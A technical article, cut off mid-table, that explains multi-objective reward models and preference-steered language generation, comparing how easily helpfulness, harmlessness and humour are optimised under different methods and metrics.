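# Trade-offs among reward-model qualities in preference-steered language generation

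## Reward models, preference weights and the trade-off curve

Preference-steered generation adjusts what a language model writes to match a stated balance of qualities, for instance mostly harmless and a little funny. A quality is any property of a text that people can score separately, such as harmlessness, helpfulness, humour or vividness. The practice grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method developers use to turn a raw language model into a chat assistant. Ordinary RLHF combines everything people like about a reply into one score, while steering keeps a separate score for each quality. This lets a children's publisher and a comedy writer get different text from the same system.

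In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) trained Llama-2-7B to follow a line such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" at the start of a prompt, then asked it which animals one can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model listed deer, ducks, geese, turkeys, elk, moose and bear, and recommended hunting as a way to spend time outdoors. With the weight split evenly, it gave much the same list but added advice to check local laws and get the proper licences. With all the weight on harmlessness, it wrote, "I'm sorry, but I can't answer this question."

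An intermediate weight does not always produce a compromise between the replies at the two extremes, because the weights act on reward scores and not directly on the text. *Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a user wants a job as a bank teller under a fake identity. With zero weight on harmlessness, the model recommends a fake driver's licence, social security card and birth certificate. With full weight, it replies that it does not understand what a "fake identity" is. Halfway between, it gives ordinary advice about CVs and references and does not mention the fake identity.

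### From pairs of replies to a score

The scores come from reward models. A reward model takes a prompt and a reply and returns one number, meant to predict how strongly people would prefer that reply on the quality in question. People are bad at giving such numbers directly but better at comparing replies, so the training data consist of pairs of replies to the same prompt, with the annotator's preferred reply marked.

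The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison, connects the pairs to the numbers. Write r(x, A) for the score of reply A to prompt x. As Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PAD*, set it out, the probability that a person prefers A to B is

P(A over B) = exp r(x, A) / (exp r(x, A) + exp r(x, B)) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points 88%. Training then minimises, over all the pairs,

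loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

The loss is 0.69 if the reward model scores both replies the same, 0.13 if it scores the preferred reply two points higher, and 2.13 if it scores the preferred reply two points lower. Training over many thousands of pairs adjusts the scores until they reproduce the annotators' choices as well as they can.

The formula uses only differences between rewards, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. The unit is almost as arbitrary. One point on a harmlessness model and one point on a humour model are different amounts of different things, and training doesn't establish how many points of one are worth a point of the other. Yang and colleagues rescale every reward to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one over their dataset. This makes the numbers convenient to handle, but the new unit reflects how much rewards vary in that dataset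 and still doesn't measure how much people care about each quality.

### Weights and the trade-off curve

When each quality has its own reward model, a list of preference weights represents how much the user values each quality. The weights are non-negative and sum to one. Scalarisation multiplies each reward by its weight and adds the results to get a single number.

Suppose someone asks for a joke about their boss, and the model can reply with a refusal, a gentle joke or an edgy joke. The last three columns give the weighted sum, with the harmlessness weight listed first.

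| Reply | Harmlessness | Humour | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.1 / 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.9 | 0.1 | **0.82** | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Gentle joke | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | **0.60** | 0.60 |
| Edgy joke | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.50 | **0.82** |

Each reply scores highest over one range of weights. The gentle joke scores 0.60 whatever the weights are, so it leads only when both other replies score below that, which happens for harmlessness weights between 0.375 and 0.625. Lowering the harmlessness weight from 0.9 to 0.65 doesn't change the top reply, but lowering it from 0.65 to 0.6 replaces a refusal with the joke. A real model has far more than three replies to choose from, which smooths the steps, but there is no general reason for equal changes in weight to produce equal changes in text.

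One reply dominates another if it scores at least as high on every quality and strictly higher on at least one. None of the three dominates another. Add a feeble pun at (0.5, 0.4), however, and the gentle joke dominates it, so there is no reason ever to want the pun. The replies that nothing dominates form the Pareto front:

```
harmlessness
0.9 |   R
0.8 |
0.7 |
0.6 |                       G
0.5 |               p
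0.4 |
0.3 |
0.2 |
0.1 |                                   E
    +----------------------------------------
       0.1         0.4     0.6         0.9   humour
```

The front runs from the refusal (R) through the gentle joke (G) to the edgy joke (E). The pun (p) lies inside the front. Along the front, more humour always means less harmlessness.

In published plots, each point represents a policy, the language model at one setting of the weights, and its coordinates are average rewards. Yang and colleagues took 2,000 test prompts, generated a reply to each at every weighting, and averaged each reward. Lee and colleagues did the same kind of sweep at eleven weightings, in steps of 0.1. The line joining the points is the trade-off curve. A method whose curve lies further out gives more of one quality for the same amount of the other, and several numerical measures summarise how far out the curve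 lies.

Weighted sums can miss some points on the front. If the gentle joke scored only (0.45, 0.45), it would still belong to the front, because neither the refusal nor the edgy joke dominates it. But its weighted sum would be 0.45 at every setting, and one of the other two always reaches at least 0.5, so no choice of weights would select it. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their proofs, which cover only the part of the front that some weighted sum can reach. They also give conditions under which the limit disappears, mainly that policies can mix freely. A policy that chooses between the refusal and the edgy joke with equal probability averages (0.5, 0.5), which beats the weaker gentle joke on both axes, though a person who asked for something half harmless and half funny would probably prefer the gentle joke.

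Li, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts*, avoid the problem in part of their training by maximising the worst weighted score instead of the sum. With equal weights and a reference point of zero, the weak joke then gets 0.225 and each of its rivals gets 0.05. Most work on steering, however, uses the weighted sum.

### The pull of the starting model

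If the weighted sum were the whole objective, training would drive the model towards whatever text scores highest, however strange that text might be. So the standard objective, in the form that Yang and colleagues use, subtracts a penalty for straying:

maximise  E[w₁r₁(x, y) + … + wₖrₖ(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the policy, y is a reply it generates to prompt x, and π₀ is the starting model (also called the reference policy), before any optimisation for these qualities. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over replies generated by π. It is zero if the two models behave identically, grows as they diverge, and is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. The coefficient β is the penalty per nat.

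This problem has an exact solution, which Lee and colleagues write out. With R for the weighted sum of rewards, the best policy is

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(R(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. In words: take the starting model's probability for each reply and multiply it by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward.

Of the three replies, weights of 0.1/0.9 favour the edgy joke. Suppose the starting model refuses 60% of the time, tells the gentle joke 39% of the time and tells the edgy one 1% of the time. With β at 0.2, refusals fall to 15%, the gentle joke rises to 79%, and the edgy joke reaches only 6% despite its high score. The divergence is 0.46 nats. Lowering β to 0.05 raises the edgy joke to 68%, but also raises the divergence to 2.8 nats. A reply with zero probability under the starting model stays at zero for any β.

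The outcome depends on the weights, the penalty strength β, what the starting model was already likely to write, and the spread of the reward scores. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, while doubling only one quality's rewards effectively raises that quality's weight. Weights of 0.5/0.5 therefore treat two qualities evenly only if their reward models' scores have about the same spread.

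### Ways of applying the weights

The methods differ mainly in where they apply the preference weights. The most direct method, multi-objective RLHF (MORLHF), uses a separate training run for each weighting. The model writes replies, the reward models score them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes the replies that scored better than expected more likely. This takes a lot of computing time. Yang and colleagues used 1,477 GPU hours for five weightings. Lee and colleagues used 102 GPU hours for eleven, though on newer hardware and with a training set about a fifth of the size. A user who wants a weighting between two of these needs another run.

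Rewarded Soups, which Ramé and colleagues proposed in 2023, needs only one run per quality. It trains a specialist for each quality, such as harmlessness or humour, from the same starting model, then averages the specialists' parameters in proportion to the weights: θ = w₁θ₁ + … + wₖθₖ. A model with parameters halfway between those of two others does not necessarily behave halfway between them, and Yang and colleagues found the averaged models consistently worse than separate runs.

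Multi-objective decoding (MOD) leaves the specialist models unchanged and combines their predictions for the next token, the word or word fragment that a model generates at each step. The models must share a vocabulary, and all of them must run for every token, so the computation needed to generate text grows with the number of qualities.

Yang and colleagues' method, Rewards-in-Context, puts target scores into the prompt. They first scored an existing dataset with the reward models, wrote each reply's scores next to its prompt, and fine-tuned the model to produce the reply from the prompt and scores. A user can then ask for high scores by setting weights, which a simple rule converts into targets. With two qualities, any weight of 0.5 or more requests the maximum, and a smaller weight requests proportionally less. On a scale from −4 to +4, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 become targets of +4 and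 +0.8. Equal weights request the maximum of both, which hardly any reply in the original data achieves. To add high-scoring examples, Yang and colleagues had the model generate 20,000 replies, threw out those below the 70th percentile on every quality, and trained on the rest. The whole process, with two such rounds, took 153 GPU hours.

Lee and colleagues write the preference weights into the prompt and train with PPO. Their addition is to shift sampling during training towards the weightings on which the current model performs worst.

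Other methods leave the language model frozen and steer it during generation. In PAD, the method of Chen and colleagues, a reward model scores the language model's ten most likely next tokens against the user's preferences, and the system picks the token with the best combination of likelihood and score. Generation takes two to three times as long, but one reward model works with several different language models without retraining. (In their notation, β multiplies the reward, so a larger β means stronger steering.) *PARM* describes a similar method, in which a single reward model takes the preference weights as an input and can be smaller than the language model it guides. Best-of-n, a cruder option, draws n complete replies and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest.

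Steering vectors don't require a reward model during text generation. A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, as it processes text, and certain directions in the space of activations correspond to properties such as a more cheerful tone. Li and colleagues describe adding a vector in such a direction at every position after the user's prompt, which makes the property more pronounced with almost no extra computation. Some researchers use "steering" only for this technique, but Lee and colleagues use it for acting on a stated preference.

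The published comparisons do not settle which method is best. Yang and colleagues found that Rewards-in-Context outperformed Rewarded Soups. Lee and colleagues found the opposite using the same base model and reward models, but on BeaverTails, a dataset of mostly harmful prompts. In both papers the authors' own method does best, which is usual in this literature and a reason to discount the rankings somewhat.

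### The reward models behind most experiments

The experiments rely heavily on the same three small reward models. Two of these were trained on HH-RLHF, a dataset that Bai and colleagues at Anthropic released in 2022. It holds about 160,000 prompts, each with a pair of replies and an annotator's choice between them, and has one part for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. The Hugging Face account Ray2333 offers a reward model for each part, both built on GPT-2 large, a language model from 2019. Ray2333 reports test-set accuracies of 0.737 for the harmlessness model (*gpt2 large harmless reward model*) and 0.726 for the helpfulness model (*gpt2 large helpful reward model*), where guessing would give 0.5. The harmlessness model's card adds that larger models do only slightly better. The models that much of this research uses to measure helpfulness and harmlessness therefore disagree with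 the annotators on more than a quarter of the test comparisons.

The humour score comes instead from *humor-no-humor* (mohameddhiab, June 2023), a classifier that sorts text into humorous and not humorous. It is built on DistilBERT, a small text-reading model, and was not trained on pairs or with a Bradley–Terry loss. Lee and colleagues use its raw output for the "humorous" class as the reward, and note that this favours brief, casual replies over long expository ones. None of the three models covers vividness.

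Yang and colleagues, Lee and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues all use this trio, and Chen and colleagues add a second reward model and judgements by GPT-4. Sharing the trio makes the results easier to compare, but a quirk in one small classifier can then affect several papers and be mistaken for a fact about humour.

The objective has the same form for every quality, so swapping the names "humour" and "helpfulness" leaves the formula unchanged. Yet when Chen and colleagues applied one method to one base model, the humour score rose far more than the helpfulness score, at least in the reward models' own units. Any such difference must come from what the formula takes as given: the starting model, the reward models, the human judgements behind them, and the trade-offs between the scores.

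## How ease of optimisation is measured

The claim that humour is easier to optimise can mean at least five different things, and a quality can look easy in one sense and hard in another.

### Five meanings of "easier"

Write J(π) for the average score of a policy's replies on one quality, over a set of test prompts, and J(π₀) for the same average under the starting model. The joke about the boss gives a case small enough to work out. The starting model's humour scores there average 0.303, with a standard deviation s₀ of 0.250. With weights of 0.1 on harmlessness and 0.9 on humour, the two penalty strengths used earlier give these results for humour:

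| Measure | Formula | β = 0.2 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gain | J(π) − J(π₀) | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Standardised gain | raw gain / s₀ | 0.96 | 2.0 |
| Gain per nat | raw gain / KL(π ‖ π₀) | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| Loss per unit gained | fall in harmlessness / raw gain | 0.67 | 1.03 |

Optimising harder doubles the gain in reward but cuts the gain per nat by about two thirds, because the changes that raise the reward most per nat come first. It is therefore unfair to compare humour at half a nat with helpfulness at three nats, even after dividing each gain by its KL. A fair comparison measures both qualities at the same KL or, better, plots the whole curve of gain against KL for each.

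The KL also depends on what counts as the starting model. Lee and colleagues compute the penalty against a reference policy that sees the same preference line in its prompt, so any change that the line "Be 80% harmless" causes by itself adds nothing to the KL.

The standardised gain has a similar ambiguity. Scores vary between prompts as well as between replies to the same prompt, but a policy controls only its replies. Suppose harmlessness scores have a standard deviation of 2 over a whole test set, mostly because some prompts are benign and others ask about bombs, but only 0.5 among replies to the same prompt. A gain of one point is then half a standard deviation by the first measure and two by the second. The within-prompt figure is closer to the variation that steering can exploit.

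Steering range needs a sweep over the weights:

steering range = J(π at the highest weight) − J(π at the lowest weight)

With β at 0.2, the joke-teller's humour averages 0.577 when humour has all the weight and 0.164 when it has none, a range of 0.413. Harmlessness has a range of only 0.278. But the starting model's harmlessness scores also vary less, with a standard deviation of 0.161. When each range is divided by the starting model's standard deviation for that quality, harmlessness has the larger range, at 1.73 compared with 1.65 for humour.

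About a third of the humour range comes from making replies less funny than the starting model's. A wide range is therefore useful to someone who wants to adjust a quality, but it doesn't show that the quality can be raised much. A narrow range can also mean that the quality was already near its maximum. *PERSONA* (2026) steers a model with personality vectors of varying strength and then gives it a personality questionnaire. Scores changed almost linearly with strength for every vector except "dependable", which levelled off. The authors conjecture that training had already made the model conscientious.

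To measure how much optimising one quality reduces the others, researchers have to score all of them before and after training. In *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026) train models on one reward at a time and report all three scores after training, but not before. Their model trained only for helpfulness scores 0.76 on helpfulness and −0.42 on humour. Zero on their scale is the average of an offline dataset, so the loss in humour can't be calculated without the starting model's score. The exchange rate also depends on the arbitrary units of both reward models. The 0.67 in the table becomes 1.04 when each quality is measured in its own standard deviations.

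### When one score varies more than another

Suppose harmlessness scores have a standard deviation of 2 and humour scores have a standard deviation of 0.2. If the user weights both at 0.5, a typical change in harmlessness moves the weighted sum by 1.0 and a typical change in humour moves it by 0.1. Harmlessness then has ten times the effect of humour, although the user asked for an even balance. To make typical changes count equally, the weights would have to be about 0.09 for harmlessness and 0.91 for humour.

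The effect is severe if training uses only the order of two replies. One such method, MO-ODPO, labels the reply with the higher weighted sum of rewards as preferred. Lee and colleagues note that the most variable reward determines this label unless the rewards share a scale. If the two scores in the example are independent and normally distributed, the label agrees with the harmlessness order in 97% of pairs and with the humour order in 53%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

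*Two is better than one* (2026) reports training a model with two rewards. One is based on agreement among the model's answers and lies between 0 and 1. The other is based on the model's certainty, and its scale depends on the size of the model's vocabulary. When the researchers added the two before normalising, the certainty reward dominated the training gradient by roughly a factor of ten, and the agreement reward had almost no effect.

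There are three common remedies, and all of them distort something.

Min–max scaling maps each reward to (r − min) / (max − min), so that every quality runs from 0 to 1. Lee and colleagues point out that this requires knowing the range in advance. A single outlier can also set the range. If humour scores lie between 0 and 1 except for one reply at 5, every other score ends up between 0 and 0.2. Agnihotri and colleagues guard against this by replacing their dataset's extremes with limits of about ±3 standard deviations. Min–max scaling also stretches a quality that hardly varies to fill the same interval as one that varies a lot.

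Yang and colleagues rescale rewards with a z-score, (r − μ) / σ. The mean μ and standard deviation σ can come from a fixed dataset, as in their work and that of Agnihotri and colleagues, or from a group of replies to the same prompt. Within a group, z-scores behave oddly when a reward is nearly all-or-nothing. If a classifier marks eight replies as funny (1) or not (0), each funny reply gets +1 when there are four of them, but a single funny reply gets +2.65. When all eight tie, there is no signal, and when they differ only slightly, dividing by σ enlarges the small differences to the same scale as large ones. *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (2026) identifies binary, tied, skewed and outlier-prone rewards as the weak cases. Its alternative sorts the replies, compresses the gaps between neighbours logarithmically, and maps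 the result to a bounded scale.

Ranks go further and discard the size of the gaps. Lee and colleagues use a softened version, which compares each reply j with the other B − 1 in its batch:

r̃ⱼ = average over the others j′ of σ(τ(rⱼ − rⱼ′))

Here σ is again the logistic function and τ sets the sharpness. For scores of 0, 0.1 and 3, a very large τ gives plain ranks of 0, 0.5 and 1, which put the middle reply halfway even though its score is close to the lowest. With τ at 1 the values are 0.26, 0.29 and 0.95, which preserve the large gap but depend again on the original scale. Lee and colleagues use these values only to choose which weightings to train on, and still train the policy itself on raw rewards.

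It also matters whether rewards are normalised before or after they are added. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used training method, standardises the sum of the rewards. *GDPO* (2026) proposes standardising each reward before adding them. In a group of four replies marked pass (1) or fail (0) for harmlessness and humour, two might be harmless but unfunny, (1, 0), one harmless and funny, (1, 1), and one funny but harmful, (0, 1). If the rewards are added first, the unfunny replies and the harmful one have equal sums and get the same signal, −0.58. If the rewards are standardised separately, the unfunny replies get −0.42 and the harmful one −0.73. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves in general that adding first discards the trade-off between rewards with equal sums. But the harmful reply scores worse here only because harmful replies are rarer than unfunny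 ones in this group. If most replies had been harmful, the penalty for harm would have been smaller.

All three remedies are reasonable ways to stop one reward from dominating another in training, but they are risky as measurements of ease because they can remove the differences that make one reward harder to raise than another. If the starting model's replies hardly differ in humour, that may be why humour is hard to raise, and a within-group z-score hides this by rescaling the humour scores to the same spread as every other reward.

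### Measures of a whole front

The commonest summary of a trade-off curve is hypervolume. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization*, scale every quality to between 0 and 1 and define it as the share of the unit square (or cube, for three qualities) that at least one policy matches or beats on every quality. Each policy covers a rectangle from the origin to its own scores, and the hypervolume is the area of the union. Two policies at (0.8, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.7) give

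0.8 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.24 + 0.28 − 0.12 = 0.40

where the last term removes the overlap. A third policy at (0.60, 0.56) adds the corner that neither of the others covers and brings the total to 0.45.

Lee and colleagues report three more numbers. For each weighting w on the grid, they take the weighted sum s(w) = w₁J₁ + … + wₖJₖ that the policy reaches when asked for that weighting. Then

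- inner product = the average of s(w) over the grid
- minimum scalarised return = the lowest s(w)
- preference gap = the highest s(w) minus the lowest

Three hypothetical systems respond differently to changes in the preference weights. In the responsive system, the scores for harmlessness and humour both change a lot. The stuck system has good scores, but its humour score hardly changes. The constant system produces the same gentle joke whatever the weights.

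| | Responsive | Stuck | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores, all weight on harmlessness | (0.80, 0.30) | (0.95, 0.50) | (0.60, 0.60) |
| Scores, equal weights | (0.60, 0.56) | (0.93, 0.52) | (0.60, 0.60) |
| Scores, all weight on humour | (0.40, 0.70) | (0.90, 0.55) | (0.60, 0.60) |
| Hypervolume | 0.45 | **0.52** | 0.36 |
| Inner product | 0.69 | **0.74** | 0.60 |
| Minimum scalarised return | 0.58 | 0.55 | **0.60** |
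| Preference gap (lower is better) | 0.22 | 0.40 | **0.00** |
| Steering range for humour | **0.40** | 0.05 | 0.00 |

The stuck system scores best on hypervolume and inner product, because its high harmlessness makes up for humour that barely changes. The constant system scores best on the other two front measures, even though it does not steer at all. Lee and colleagues warn that a policy that ignores the preference can also have a small gap, so they read the gap together with the minimum return and the front. The minimum return drops when a quality is low, but not when one is stuck at a respectable level. None of the four measures identifies the quality responsible.

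Hypervolume also needs a reference point, the corner from which the rectangles start. Lee and colleagues place it slightly below the worst score any method gets on each quality, so adding one very poor method to the comparison can increase every other method's hypervolume. They report 10.59 for their method on harmlessness and helpfulness and 8.87 on humour and helpfulness. The axes have different units and the reference points differ, so the lower figure does not show that humour is harder to optimise.

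Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, tackle the weak-quality problem directly. They steer several qualities at once, take each quality's change Δₖ from the unsteered score, and compute

geometric gain = ± exp(average of ln |Δₖ|)

with a plus sign only if every quality improved. (They add a tiny constant inside the logarithm so that it never meets a zero.) Gains of 6, 6 and 0.1 average a flattering 4.0, while the geometric gain is 1.5. There is a quirk below zero, though. Changes of 6, 6 and −0.1 give −1.5, whereas 0.1, 0.1 and −0.1 give −0.1, so once a single quality slips, larger improvements on the others make the result *worse*. Ghasemi and colleagues also report the fraction of targeted qualities that improve and the smallest improvement among them. The smallest improvement is the simplest of these figures, and probably the most useful for spotting a quality that refuses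 to move.

### Measures that need no reward model

A pairwise win rate comes from showing a judge two replies to the same prompt, one from each policy, and asking which has more of the quality. Agnihotri and colleagues write it as an average probability:

win rate on quality k = E[Pₖ(reply from π preferred to reply from μ)]

with μ the policy to beat. If μ is the starting model, 50% means no change, whatever the quality. They prove that a policy's win rate rises exactly when its average reward does, provided that the gaps between the two policies' scores spread symmetrically around their mean. Without that condition, the two can part ways. If one reply in twenty gains 20 points and the other nineteen each lose 0.1, the average rises by 0.9, and a judge who always picks the higher score gives the new policy a win rate of 5%.

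Win rates also have a ceiling, so a slight improvement that everyone can see wins as often as a large one. Disagreement pulls win rates towards 50%, which makes a quality that is hard to judge look harder to steer than it is. For example, if the true rate is 80% but the judge guesses on 30% of pairs, the observed rate is 71%.

The judge can be a person or a language model. All the other measures are proxies for human judgement, but detecting small differences with human judges takes many comparisons. Distinguishing a 65% win rate on humour from a 60% win rate on helpfulness, with a 95% interval for the difference that excludes zero, takes roughly 700 comparisons for each quality. Much recent work uses a language model as the judge instead, and often asks it to grade a single reply rather than compare two.

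The most developed version grades expression and coherence separately. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, apply it to 36 writing traits, among them similes, imagery and formal tone. GPT-4.1-mini scores how strongly a reply shows the trait, from 0 to 100, and separately how coherent the reply is, also from 0 to 100. The second score is there because a strong enough steering vector will turn any text into word salad. For each trait they tune the vector as follows:

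1. Try whole-number strengths from 1 to 5 at layers 16 and 20 of the model, with five random questions for each combination.
2. Keep the layer and strength with the highest average expression among those whose average coherence is at least 75.
3. Search again around that strength in steps of 0.1, up to 0.5 either way, under the same rule.
4. Stop early if expression reaches 90 with coherence still at 75 or more.

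The result is the strongest expression of the trait that the search could find while keeping coherence acceptable. This is close to what someone choosing between qualities wants to know, and coherence serves the same purpose as KL in the reward-based measures. However, the result depends on the chosen coherence threshold. Earlier work generally used 50, and a trait that damages the text as it grows stronger will look much easier to optimise at 50 than at 75. The threshold also applies to the average over five questions, so four replies at 90 and one at 20 would still pass at 75.

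I would be more cautious about the expression score itself.

 

The judge's designers checked it against human judgments only for evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Nobody has shown that it grades similes or rhyme equally well. Subbiah and colleagues also use the same judge to filter the examples behind each vector, tune the strength and report the result. They acknowledge that this gives a best case. A score of 80 for formal tone means little if the unsteered model already gets 75, so Ghasemi and colleagues, whose judge scores each quality from 0 to 10, subtract the unsteered score. They also repeat one full evaluation with a second judge.

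For their summarising and email tasks, Subbiah and colleagues also have GPT-4o grade how well a text follows each of a user's preferences, on a scale from −2 to 2. Averaging these grades can again hide a failure on one preference, since grades of 2, 2, 2 and −2 give a decent average of 1.

*BILLY* (2025) has three language models each divide 100 points among the qualities in a reply, and the researchers average the results. This format has limits for comparing qualities because the points must add up to 100. A reply that becomes more creative has to lose points elsewhere, even if it is just as environmentally minded as before, so the scoring itself creates a trade-off. When the researchers steered towards creativity and environmentalism together, creativity scored higher, and they suspect that creative wording is easier for a judge to notice.

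### Comparing qualities and comparing methods

A measure can compare how easily two qualities are optimised only if it does not depend on the scale of their scores. Multiplying every humour score by ten, for example, leaves the text unchanged, so if this changes how a measure ranks humour against helpfulness, the measure partly reflects the units of the scores.

| Measure | Effect of multiplying humour scores by ten | Valid comparison |
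|---|---|---|
| Raw gain, gain per nat, raw steering range | Ten times larger | Methods, on the same quality |
| Loss per unit gained | Ten times larger or smaller | Methods, on the same pair of qualities |
| Hypervolume | Ten times larger for every method | Methods, on the same qualities with the same reference point |
| Inner product, minimum scalarised return, preference gap | The order of the methods can change | Methods, once the scales are fixed |
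| Standardised gain or range | None | Qualities, at equal KL and on the same prompts |
| Pairwise win rate | None | Qualities, if the judge is about equally reliable on each |
| Judged expression, minus the unsteered score | None | Qualities, with the same judge and coherence threshold |

The inner product is the measure most sensitive to rescaling, because it adds the qualities together. In the invented example, the stuck system scores higher than the responsive one, 0.74 to 0.69. When the humour scores are multiplied by ten, the responsive system scores higher, 3.6 to 3.2. Hypervolume at least keeps the methods in the same order, provided the reference point is rescaled with the scores.

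## Which qualities move and which do not

Most direct comparisons of helpfulness, harmlessness and humour use the same three small reward models, but their results differ on which quality is easiest to raise. In one set of experiments, helpfulness reaches the highest score. In another, humour gains about ten times as many points as helpfulness, but harmlessness does as well as humour when GPT-4 judges the replies.

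### A separate model for each quality

The simplest comparison is to train one model per reward and score every model on all three qualities. Agnihotri and colleagues did this with PPO, starting each model from Llama-3.1-8B. Each row below is one trained model.

| Trained only on | Helpfulness | Humour | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | **0.69** | −0.33 | −0.18 |
| Humour | −0.80 | **0.50** | −0.39 |
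| Harmlessness | −0.80 | −0.90 | **0.43** |

The scores are in standard deviations from the average of an existing dataset. If they followed a normal distribution, a score of 0.69 would be higher than about 75% of the dataset, 0.50 higher than about 69%, and 0.43 higher than about 67%. Harmlessness has the lowest score, as it does on the four other base models in the paper. This is odd because a refusal is harmless almost by definition and takes little skill.

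However, the paper doesn't give the untrained model's scores. If that model started at, say, 0.3 on helpfulness and −0.5 on harmlessness, then helpfulness rose by 0.39 and harmlessness by 0.93, which would make harmlessness the easier of the two to raise.

Comparing the trained models with each other avoids this problem. The gap between the best and worst of the three models is 1.49 for helpfulness, 1.40 for humour and 0.82 for harmlessness. By this measure, humour moves nearly as much as helpfulness, and harmlessness still moves least. But part of each gap comes from how far a quality drops when training ignores it. For instance, the model trained on harmlessness scores −0.90 on humour, whereas the model trained on humour scores only −0.39 on harmlessness.

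The figure of 0.43 also seems to understate how high harmlessness can go. Agnihotri and colleagues trained the same base model on humour and harmlessness together, using their own method to maximise humour while setting a minimum for harmlessness. The model scored 0.45 on humour and 0.53 on harmlessness, with a standard deviation of 0.05 on harmlessness over five runs. It was therefore more harmless than the model trained on harmlessness alone. The PPO runs lasted only 25 batches and probably stopped well short of the maximum. Five of the six methods in this comparison left harmlessness above humour, the opposite of the order in the table.

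Each model could also write only 64 tokens per reply, or about 50 words, which limits how helpful an answer can be and leaves little room to set up a joke. In one example, a user asks what two-factor authentication is and how it helps with online safety. The model trained on helpfulness explains it in two sentences. The model trained on humour replies, "What do you mean by two factor authentication?" The humour classifier favours brief, casual text like this, even though the reply isn't funny.

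### Steering the same qualities during generation

Chen and colleagues did score the starting model, so their results include gains as well as final scores. They used PAD to steer a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B token by token, and scored the replies with the same three reward models. The table shows the results of steering towards one quality at a time on two prompt sets, P-Soups and HelpSteer2. The win rates come from GPT-4's comparisons of the steered replies with the unsteered ones.

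| | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Humour |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-Soups, reward score | 1.06 → 1.31 | 0.83 → 1.03 | −0.93 → 1.50 |
| P-Soups, win rate | 74% | 92% | 88% |
| HelpSteer2, reward score | 0.56 → 0.89 | 0.50 → 1.11 | −0.56 → 1.57 |
| HelpSteer2, win rate | 62% | 87% | 92% |

On P-Soups, the humour score rose by 2.43 and the helpfulness score by 0.25, but the two scores use different units, so these gains can't be compared directly. By win rate, harmlessness is about level with humour, slightly ahead on P-Soups and slightly behind on HelpSteer2. Helpfulness trails humour by 14 percentage points on one dataset and 30 on the other.

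Helpfulness was the hardest quality to improve here, although it reached the highest score in the PPO experiment. The two results are compatible because a model that is already fairly helpful can finish with a high helpfulness score after improving only a little.

The evidence on harmlessness is mixed. The small harmlessness model scored the steered P-Soups replies higher than the unsteered ones, and GPT-4 preferred 92% of the steered replies. But ArmoRM, another reward model, which scores several qualities at once, gave the unsteered replies 0.97 for harmlessness and the steered ones 0.93. ArmoRM's scores were already close to 1 before steering, which may have left little room for an increase but doesn't explain the decrease.

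The sample instructions that Chen and colleagues print tell GPT-4 to give an overall score based on helpfulness, harmlessness, accuracy, creativity and detail, among other things, but don't mention humour. If the humour comparisons used similar wording, part of the 88% win rate reflects replies that were better in general, whether or not they were funnier.

When Chen and colleagues used only a prompt to ask the model to be harmless, helpful and humorous, its humour score on P-Soups fell from −0.93 to −1.28. GPT-4 still preferred its replies on humour 71% of the time. Either the classifier failed to detect the humour or GPT-4 was rewarding something else. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that reward scores and GPT-4's judgements are sometimes inconsistent, and suggest that the reward model can be unreliable.

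### The same scorers with a different method

The comparison of steering methods is more revealing, because it keeps the prompts, the base model and the scorers fixed. These are the changes in reward score on P-Soups, measured from the unsteered model:

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Humour |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAD | +0.25 | +0.20 | **+2.43** |
| MetaAligner, a second model that rewrites the reply | **+0.69** | +0.06 | +0.19 |
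| Asking for the quality in the prompt | −0.24 | +0.04 | +0.14 |
| Best-of-10, with PAD's reward model choosing | +0.15 | +0.26 | +0.14 |

MetaAligner gained nearly three times as much helpfulness as PAD but less than a tenth as much humour. A change of units can't easily explain this difference, because the two gains would fall in the same order for both methods only if one point of humour were worth less than 0.10 points of helpfulness or more than 3.6. On HelpSteer2, MetaAligner raised helpfulness by 0.90 and lowered humour by 0.21, so humour ranks second there whatever the units.

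Which qualities move also depends on the decoding method. Best-of-10 improved harmlessness slightly more than token-by-token steering did, but it raised humour by only 0.14, which is less than the score varied between runs. In the same comparison, token-by-token steering raised humour by 1.74, a large gain, though smaller than the 2.43 in the main experiment. Best-of-10 chooses among finished replies, so it can't produce a joke that none of the ten contains, whereas steering each token can lead the model to text it would seldom have written by itself.

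Steering strength also affects the scores. As Chen and colleagues increased the weight on the reward, the scores rose at first, but past a certain point helpfulness and harmlessness began to fall. They attribute this decline to the model straying too far from what the base model learned.

Finally, they applied PAD to four other base models:

| Base model | Humour score | Win rate, helpfulness | Win rate, harmlessness | Win rate, humour |
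|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, instruction-tuned | −0.10 → 0.53 | 64% | **100%** | 72% |
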